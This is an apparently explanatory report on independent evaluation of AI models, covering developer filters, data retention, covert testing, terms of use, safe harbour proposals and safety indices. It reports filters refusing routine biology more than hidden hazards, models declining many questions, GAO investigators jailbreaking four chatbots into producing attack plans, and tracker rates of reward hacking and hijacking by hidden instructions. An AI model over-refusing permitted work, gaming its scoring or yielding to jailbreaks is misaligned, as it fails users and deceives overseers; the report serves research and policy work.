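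That choice makes sense for someone worried about misuse, since an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out. It also means a closed model can score higher than an open-weight one because of its filter, even if the two would respond identically without it. BioSecBench-Refusal is more useful for finding which part of a system needs fixing.

### Anthropic's case for broad filters

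Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It argued that a narrow filter would be too easy to get around. Attackers have strong reasons to keep looking for gaps, and the same question about a software flaw can come from a defender or an attacker.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a small group of biology questions related to bioweapons, and was no longer certain that this was enough. Part of its evidence came from a test on viruses used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic decided to release Fable 5 sooner with broad filters and narrow them later. It also argued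 that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for the user than no answer.

Blocking is also the filters' purpose. In Anthropic's own tests of offensive hacking, with the fallback turned off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. More than 1,000 hours of outside attempts in a bug bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards), though AISI made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

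The BioSecBench-Refusal results weaken the argument for broader filters. In nearly every combination that Wintermute and colleagues tested, refusals were more common on routine research than on tasks with a hidden hazard. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). The researchers concluded that the filters reacted mostly to words such as "pathogen", so a broader filter may block more legitimate biology without catching many more concealed threats. However, they tested earlier Claude models, and Fable 5's new classifiers may perform differently.

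Anthropic has since relaxed the approach for some models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, released in July, answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas than Fable 5.

### The 30-day rule and ARC Prize's secret questions

The data retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 gave some evaluators a reason not to send their prompts. Under the rule, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days and then deletes them, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. Anthropic already stored data from ordinary consumer accounts.

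The rule exists because some attacks can't be seen in a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, or spread an espionage campaign over many conversations. Anthropic says it can detect such patterns only by keeping the requests and analysing them together. It has promised not to train models on this data. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations, and it logs every time a person accesses them.

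These protections may satisfy a bank, but ARC Prize's puzzles measure whether a system can work out something unfamiliar, so the scores lose their meaning if a developer or its model has seen the questions. To test a closed model, ARC Prize has to send its "semi-private" questions to the developer's servers. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have held a copy for a month, and longer if its systems flagged any of them. Even if Anthropic kept its promises, a security breach or a mistake could expose the questions, and ARC Prize could not make them secret again.

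ARC Prize already accepts a small risk that some questions will leak over time even with zero retention, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It releases new versions of its benchmarks roughly once a year and watches for models whose scores on the semi-private questions move suspiciously close to their scores on the public ones. But exempting Anthropic from its zero-retention requirement would have exposed the questions it uses to compare everyone else's models.

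ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 at launch, and said it would publish results if it could get them without handing over the questions. The same retention rule applied to Anthropic's other customers. ARC Prize was able to test Claude Opus 5, which is not on Anthropic's list of models subject to the rule. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's verified scores as of 24 July, its release day. The EU's code of practice also has a rule about storing evaluators' test inputs.

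Anthropic made the rule more flexible later in the year. In June, its policy offered no zero-retention option for Fable 5. In September, the company announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, while Anthropic's software checks it for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. As of November, the default retention period was still 30 days. The temporary exception covered customers' "own internal business applications", according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and it is unclear whether running a public benchmark would qualify.

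ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5, and its *Results* gives the model 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The table lists the model's June release date but not the date of the tests or the arrangement that made them possible. The zero-retention exception is a plausible explanation, but neither organisation has confirmed it.

Neither Fable 5 nor Fable 5.1 has a score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. The data retention rule may not be the reason, because Claude Opus 5.5 is not subject to it and also lacks a score. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000, and it tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one of two reasoning settings because it had little time. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three versions, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

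## Testing a model without the developer's permission

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a model without the developer's permission. It can buy access like any other customer, run the weights itself if the developer has published them, or test covertly by posing as an ordinary user. These methods are usually possible only after the model is released, so the results come too late to influence the release decision.

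### What each route can measure

| Route | What it can measure | What it misses | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary paid access | The answers that typical users get, and how often they are wrong | What the model could do without its filters | Terms of use, regional blocks, account suspension |
| Published weights | The model's abilities without outside filters, its internal activity, the effect of further training | The developer's own service, with its filters and instructions | The cost of hardware, sometimes the licence |
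| Covert testing | How the filters and the developer's monitoring respond to a user who seems dangerous | What the model could do without its filters | The same obstacles as for ordinary access |

Ordinary access works well for questions about what users see. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 600 answers are enough to estimate a rate like that to within four percentage points, if the questions are a fair sample.

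Without the developer's permission, it is harder to find out why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders often can't tell whether the provider blocked a request or the model refused it. The developer can also change or retire the model during a study.

Testers avoid both problems when a developer has published a model's weights, because they can run a fixed copy of the model. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations since March 2023, and labels 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, labelled "No company involvement", cover Chinese models. One is on DeepSeek-V3, one is on DeepSeek-R1, and one covers both DeepSeek models and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. DeepSeek could not have prevented the tests of V3 and R1, because it had published their weights.

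Working without the developer seems to delay evaluations. METR published its GPT-5 report on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Its report on DeepSeek-R1 appeared about six weeks after that model's release.

The US government has used published weights too. In September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation comparing DeepSeek models, which it ran from downloaded weights, with American models.

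### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

A developer that knows about a test can watch the tester's account more closely than usual or leave it alone, whereas it treats a covert tester like any other customer.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the GAO to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI.

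The GAO had used this method before. *Investigative Operations*, an older GAO testimony to Congress, describes how investigators covertly tested federal agencies' security, then told the agencies about the tests and suggested fixes. Testing private companies' products was more unusual.

The GAO chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about economic damage. Safeguards on all four platforms responded in some way, such as by refusing requests, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. After doing research and consulting experts, the GAO judged the plans largely viable.

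The tests also gave some evidence about how companies monitor their chatbots. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A covert tester therefore needs to save each answer as it arrives.

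The GAO showed that each platform's safeguards could fail, but not how often. It ran one test per platform and agreed with Anthropic that one test each was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots.

The GAO also did not measure how much the chatbots would help an attacker. It acknowledged that many of the details were already on the internet, but said that AI had produced in hours what could have taken weeks or months, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Testing that claim would have required a comparison group that used only ordinary web searches. When Anthropic questioned the advantage over such searches, the GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope.

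Outsiders can't easily check the results either. The GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers, so that nobody could copy the method. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses with its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but it was testing its own product. The GAO published its report on 18 November, about six months after the tests, and Google had already objected that the tests involved earlier models.

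### What the terms of use forbid

An ordinary customer who copied the GAO's approach would break the terms of at least two of the four companies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to get around its guardrails, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". OpenAI tells users they may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services", and its *Services Agreement* for business customers contains almost the same ban.

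Anthropic allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. For example, a company can use Claude to look for vulnerabilities in its own network. But Claude belongs to Anthropic, so someone who wants to jailbreak Claude needs Anthropic's permission.

Some terms also restrict attempts to learn how a model works. The French developer Mistral forbids customers to "attempt to discover the source code or underlying components" of its products, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Mistral's examples of components include algorithms and weights, so the ban could cover working out a closed model's design from its answers.

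Restrictions on automation can be another obstacle. A benchmark with thousands of questions needs software to send them, but OpenAI's general terms forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's consumer terms also restrict scraping. Evaluators can usually automate their tests legitimately by paying for the API, although the results may not match what people see in the app.

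Testers in some countries can't buy access. Anthropic forbids the use of its products outside the regions it supports, and also bans unauthorised resale and proxy services, which could otherwise relay a tester's prompts. Testers outside those regions would need Anthropic's help to examine even a model on general sale.

Anthropic may limit, suspend or terminate a user's access even if it only suspects a violation, and a banned user is not allowed to return through another account. For a university lab, losing access could end several unrelated projects that depend on the same models.

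Researchers may also struggle to tell whether a test is allowed. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails, but they differed on much else. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had specific rules against spreading misinformation. A researcher testing whether the five companies' chatbots would write a false news story would have to interpret five sets of rules, any of which could change during the study.

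### The DeWitt clause

Database companies restricted testing by contract long before AI developers did. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published a benchmark on which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then changed its licence so that customers could still run benchmarks but needed its approval to publish the results. Other database companies adopted similar bans, which became known as DeWitt clauses.

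The AI terms quoted above restrict testing, not publishing the results. Anthropic's rules on platform abuse, for instance, don't mention benchmarks. But the terms can still deter safety researchers from publishing, because a published jailbreak is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. Longpre and colleagues found that some researchers share findings only with close contacts because they are unsure what they may publish.

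Midjourney, an image-generation company, responded more like Oracle. Reid Southen, an artist who later co-wrote the safe harbour paper with Longpre, found that Midjourney's system had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney also changed its terms to penalise such research. In the terms, the company warned users that if they deliberately infringed copyright and this cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

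### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to punish researchers for honest safety testing. More than 100 researchers supported the idea in an open letter to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian news site citing the Washington Post.

One of the proposal's two parts, the legal safe harbour, would protect researchers from lawsuits by the developer. It would cover claims under two US laws in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them to sue over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. The developer would also waive any terms of use that forbade the research.

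Longpre and colleagues had some reason to expect legal trouble. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A developer's promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges, however, and generating certain images is a crime in some places even when it is done to test a system.

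The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised. It would also run a research access programme with independent review of applications, and could not restrict research just because the findings might hurt the company.

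In return, researchers would have to follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. They would report each flaw promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and avoid harming users or looking at other people's data.

Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but they reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, because it would let a company withdraw the protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

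OpenAI adopted part of the proposal before it was published, extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear, and they recorded no similar change by another developer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 clauses against bypassing safeguards contain no exception for research. A separate research policy can waive such a ban, so researchers have to read both documents.

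### Would a safe harbour protect attackers?

Developers restrict adversarial testing because attackers can use the same prompts. Someone planning a crime could claim to be a researcher, and once the model has given them a dangerous answer, it can't be taken back by investigating them later.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose it. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a developer could still sue an attacker who had only pretended to do research.

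The argument for protecting researchers who test without permission is less convincing for account suspensions, because a developer that sees someone asking about explosives may have to suspend the account before anyone can review that person's conduct. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty, and they suggest two ways to handle it. Universities or other trusted organisations could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant. Or developers could keep control of access but offer a fair appeal. Vetting seems better for the most dangerous topics, since an appeal begins only after the suspension and possibly after the harm.

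Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences already let people apply for access with adjusted safeguards. But Anthropic sets the eligibility rules, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted outsiders to decide who qualifies, partly because they worried about favouritism. They reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes.

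The GAO's investigators got past the safeguards without permission, and an attacker could ignore the terms of use just as easily, so the bans probably deter honest researchers more than criminals. But the GAO considered its own prompts too dangerous to publish. The case for letting researchers test models is therefore stronger than the case for letting them publish everything they find.

### Access that a provider can withdraw

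Even with a safe harbour, testers of a closed model would depend on its developer to keep the service running. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for analysing this dependence. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design, such as the choice of tasks and scoring, from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and model access. It then examines the terms of access, whether the resources are adequate for the test, and how independent the evaluator is as a result.

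In this framework, an evaluator has "high" independence if it controls the design, running and publication of its tests and is limited only by its resources. Its independence is "partial" if it controls the design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. One was Uhura, which tests models' scientific knowledge and truthfulness in African languages. An African research community designed it, but ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI. Uhura was only partly independent because, if OpenAI had ended the credits or Anthropic had closed the account, the team could not have repeated the test on those models without finding another way to access them.

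Only two projects reached the high level. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant to buy computing power for its speech recognition tests. The South African SAfriSenti project, which studies whether models can recognise the sentiment of a text, used its institutions' hardware and some cloud services.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The more informative result is that no project that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. With only 12 projects, this is a pattern in the cases they found and not a statistical finding.

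Government institutes can be in a similar position. Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In all three, the lead institutes ran the models, and neither Kenya nor Canada had a documented role in running them. Kenya wrote new test tasks about fraud and phishing for one exercise, but according to the reports, a lead institute ran them. Canada is a wealthy country, which suggests that a lack of money is not the whole explanation, though either country may have chosen its role.

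The same reasoning applies to METR. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free usage, which they could stop providing. METR's tests of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 did not depend on such support.

Differences in access and enforcement can influence which models researchers study. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues observed that independent adversarial testing concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could run Meta's Llama models on their own computers without the risk of losing an account, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Neither fact is a good reason to think those models needed testing most.

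## How published comparisons record developers that did not take part

Unequal access leaves gaps in published comparisons of AI companies and their models. A missing entry may mean that the developer declined to take part, that it never answered, that nobody asked it, or that the evaluators had no way to run the test. Some of the conventions for recording these gaps make all four cases look alike.

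The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, partly from a survey that only five of them answered. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies about how much they disclose, and scored 13. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested the behaviour of four OpenAI models and explains why it left out a fifth.

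| Convention | Example | What a reader still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the developer out | Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 | Whether the other ten declined, did not answer or dropped out for another reason |
| Leave a blank | ARC Prize's results give no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5 | Whether anyone tried to run the test |
| Write "not mentioned" or something similar | The Future of Life Institute enters "No public stance" for three Chinese companies on the EU's code of practice | Whether the company has made a decision in private |
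| State that the developer declined | The Future of Life Institute enters "Declined to sign" for Meta on the same code | Why it declined |
| Fill the gap from public material | Wan and colleagues compiled the information on six companies themselves | What the company would have added |
| Score non-participation itself | The Future of Life Institute counts survey engagement as one of 37 indicators | How much of the final grade reflects silence |
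| Give the practical reason | Bowman and colleagues explain that OpenAI's o3-pro did not work with their tools | How the model would have done |

### One report, several labels

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, varies its wording by indicator. It distinguishes refusal from silence and partial participation in its entries on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Meta's entry is "Declined to sign", while those for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are "No public stance". xAI's entry shows that it signed only the chapter on safety and security.

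The institute could write "declined" because Meta had rejected the code publicly. A company that turns down a request in a private email leaves no public record, so it may get the same label as one that never replied.

Another set of entries covers the G7's Hiroshima process, in which companies fill in a standard questionnaire about their safety practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Meta, xAI and Mistral are marked "No Submission". The three Chinese companies are marked the same way, with a note that they are not based in a G7 country. The note offers a possible reason, but it doesn't show whether anyone had invited those companies to submit.

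The institute records "None received" for all four companies that did not return its survey. The main text uses slightly harsher wording for xAI, which "failed to submit for the first time", than for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which "did not submit". Neither phrase shows whether the company decided against answering. But the institute does state that it emailed the survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so readers can tell that the companies were asked and had about six weeks to respond.

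### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The AI Safety Index can include a company without its agreement, and a company that doesn't respond to the institute still gets a grade. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' positions on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and by whether the companies were still investing in the most advanced systems. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

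The 37 indicators fall into six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms, and governance. Most of the evidence comes from public sources, including technical reports, company policies, benchmark results, and news coverage. The 35-question survey adds information that companies rarely publish. Sixteen of its questions are about whistleblowing policies, and six are about external testing before release, including whether the evaluators have financial or governance ties to the company. When a company skips the survey, the public therefore has less information about how outsiders tested its models.

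A panel of seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

| Company | Answered the survey | Score | Grade | Grade in the winter 2025 edition |
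| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The five companies that answered took the top five places, with a mean score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. If answering were unrelated to rank, this would happen only once in 126 times, so the pattern is probably not a coincidence. It does not establish whether answering raised the scores.

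Answering the survey counts directly toward only one indicator, survey engagement, which is one of ten in the information-sharing domain. If the experts had weighted those ten equally, moving from the worst to the best possible mark for the survey would have changed the overall score by about 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). That is a small part of the 1.25-point gap between the companies that answered and those that didn't, but it is enough to have put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, since only 0.01 points separated them. If those two had changed places, the ranking would no longer have split cleanly between the two groups.

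The survey also affects grades indirectly, because the experts could use the answers as evidence for other indicators. The answers do not always help the company. OpenAI's, for example, revealed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A company that had no such requirement and skipped the survey would not have given the experts that evidence.

Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba Cloud gives a rough check on the size of the indirect effect. Only Z.ai answered, but the two companies received the same letter grade in five of the six domains, including information sharing. In the sixth, governance, which covers whistleblowing, Alibaba Cloud got a D-. Z.ai, which had published no whistleblowing policy, got an F even though it answered 16 questions about whistleblowing.

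More likely, most of the gap arose because companies with better practices had more to report and were more willing to report it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published detailed safety frameworks and test results, which the experts could have read without any survey. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no safety framework.

The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The experts sometimes disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation.

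### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Meta answered the survey after not answering the previous one, while xAI stopped answering after responding to earlier editions. This may have affected their rankings, but both companies' records also changed in other ways.

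xAI did badly on matters that its answers could hardly have altered. The institute had added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. xAI got an F there, and reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors. Reviewers also criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could carry out AI research.

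The institute's criticism that it found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI may have more to do with the missing survey response. Nine of the survey questions were about safety practices, frameworks and teams, so the survey was an obvious place for xAI to describe such a team if it had one.

Besides answering questions, Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, run more internal and external evaluations, and offered rewards to people who found flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The new indicators probably did not help Meta, which got a D- for current harms after reviewers cited its record on children's safety, so it seems to have risen despite that part of the index.

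The survey may have helped Meta most in governance, where Meta received a D+ and xAI an F. Meta was one of two companies that had no published whistleblowing policy but gave the institute or the public some related information. Under the institute's grade boundaries, the gap in their governance grades accounts for 0.1 to 0.3 of the 0.67 points separating Meta and xAI overall. Only part of that gap can be due to the survey, because Meta also lost credit for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company.

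The ranks also make the changes look larger than the scores do. Only 0.23 points separate Z.ai in fifth place from xAI in seventh. Alibaba Cloud overtook xAI without answering the survey or improving on its D-, which had been the lowest grade in the previous edition. The panel also had a new member, Robert Trager of Oxford University. Experts can choose their own weights, so one new grader could affect close rankings.

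xAI's silence probably cost it something, and Meta's answers probably helped, but two companies with so many other changes can't show how much. The institute could find out more directly by having some experts grade the companies with the survey answers removed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index, which reached its third edition in 2025, measures disclosure, not safety. Each of its 100 indicators describes information that a company should make public, such as where it got its training data or how much computing power it used. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

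The researchers asked companies to write their own transparency reports. Seven of the 13 companies they scored did so: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They used AI agents to help search and checked everything the agents found.

The average score across all 13 companies was 40.69. The average was about 54 for the seven companies that wrote their own reports and about 25 for the six that did not, calculated from the group averages and yearly changes that Wan and colleagues report. The researchers conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

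Most of that difference comes from the companies with the highest and lowest scores. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all three wrote their own reports. The three lowest, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 15, and the researchers compiled the information for all of them. Among the seven companies in between, those that wrote reports and those that didn't both averaged in the mid-30s. Anthropic, which did not write a report, scored higher than OpenAI, which did. For the large developers that most readers will be comparing, whether a company wrote a report is therefore a poor guide to its score.

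The earlier editions provide better evidence because they allow an estimate of what participation added, which the xAI and Meta comparison does not. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies from public information alone, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they required companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. The researchers could count which facts in the reports had not been public before. The reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which explains much of the rise. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half of their points from this new information.

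Changes in a single company's score between 2024 and 2025 are hard to interpret. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, while Mistral's fell by 37. Meta submitted a report in both years, and its score fell by 29 points. The researchers also replaced many of the indicators, which makes the two years harder to compare.

Filling a gap from public material is fairer in a transparency index than in a safety index. If a careful researcher can't find out how much energy a company used for training, the company has not been open about it, whatever the reason, and a low score is correct. But searching public material can't establish whether the company has a good unpublished plan for stopping a dangerous model. The main risk for Wan and colleagues is overlooking something a company has published, which a company that takes part can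 point out.

A bigger problem is that Wan and colleagues name the 13 companies they scored but not the ten others they contacted. Readers of the ranking therefore can't tell which of the ten declined, which did not reply and which the researchers dropped for other reasons. The omission also makes the industry appear more willing to take part, because seven companies are a majority of 13 but less than a third of 23.

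Omitting companies could also affect the average. If all ten unranked companies had scored 15, like the bottom three, the average for the 23 companies would have been about 30 instead of 41. There is no particular reason to think they would have scored that low, but the published average covers only the companies in the ranking.

### OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models

Comparisons of model behaviour usually depend more on whether evaluators can run a company's models than on the company's answers. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They tested for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with crimes and undermining human oversight, and both published their findings on 27 August.

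Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it considered a representative sample of OpenAI's most widely used models. It did not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time. Bowman and colleagues explain that they wanted to change their tools as little as possible, and o3-pro was incompatible with the interface those tools supported best. They also note that GPT-5 had not yet been released. OpenAI did not refuse in either case, and readers can see why each model is missing.

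Anthropic could presumably have adapted its tools to o3-pro with more work, so "could not test" partly means "chose not to spend the time". But the explanation gives readers enough information to see that the obstacle was on Anthropic's side.

The researchers also recorded which tests they left out. Anthropic could not run tests that required reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI (2025) left out one kind of test, on protecting secrets in developers' instructions, because the two companies structure those instructions differently, which would have made the comparison unfair. Readers can easily miss such gaps in a ranking, because every model has a score and only the list of tests is shorter.

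Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models so that the tests could run. The companies warned against exact comparisons, partly because each had deeper access to its own models and knew them better. Combining the two reports to rank all six models would ignore that warning.

OpenAI also had to decide how to record a model's refusal to answer. In its tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI reported these refusals separately from wrong answers, which shows that Claude often avoided making things up but was also less useful. Counting every refusal as an error would have hidden the difference between declining to answer and answering wrongly. Scoring blocked prompts as failures creates a similar problem, because it mixes a filter's behaviour with a model's ability.

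The arrangement depended on the companies' continuing cooperation. The two had given each other special access for the tests, and Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. If OpenAI had tried to repeat the tests without that access, a missing Claude score would have had a different explanation from the missing o3-pro score.

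### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, covers 17 indicators in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, including ideological bias and how easily hidden instructions can hijack a model. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), did it in 50.9% of cases, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%.

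The tracker's results include Grok even though xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey about its safety practices, so ignoring a survey does not necessarily keep a company's models out of a behavioural test. However, the reward-hacking score doesn't measure whether xAI has a safety team, so it can't replace the information missing from the institute's index.

How Gray Swan chooses models to test is less clear. Press accounts of the tracker give results but no selection rule. They mention Gemini 3.8 Flash in the reward-hacking test, and Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon in the test of hidden instructions, where those two had the best results. Gray Swan may have run all three on both tests, since the accounts name only some of the models. Without a published rule, a reader who found Gemini 4 missing from one list could not tell whether Google had objected, the test had failed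 to run, or Gray Swan had not yet tested it.

The choice matters because Google's results differ greatly between the two tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reward-hacking rate in the press accounts, while hidden instructions hijacked Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time. These figures measure different weaknesses in different models, so they can't support a general verdict on Google's models.

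Gray Swan has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it assesses. Nvidia's models did poorly in both tests above, and one model was the most vulnerable of all to hidden instructions, at 94.3%. These results count against any suspicion that Gray Swan favored its partner. But if Nvidia's models were missing from a future test, readers would have good reason to ask why.

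### Recording the reason for a gap

Of the conventions in use, only a stated reason can distinguish all four cases that a gap might represent, while a blank distinguishes none. "Declined" identifies one case, and the Future of Life Institute's "None received", together with the date of its survey, rules out another. Filling a gap from public material makes the comparison more complete but can hide that there was a gap, unless the evaluators name the companies concerned, as Wan and colleagues do.

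An evaluator wouldn't need much space to record the reason. Entries could look like these:

- Declined: "Invited 20 April, declined 4 May, citing lack of staff time."
- Did not answer: "Invited 20 April, no reply by 3 June."
- Was not asked: "Not invited, no model in the top ten on 11 April."
- Could not be tested: "Not run, incompatible with our software."

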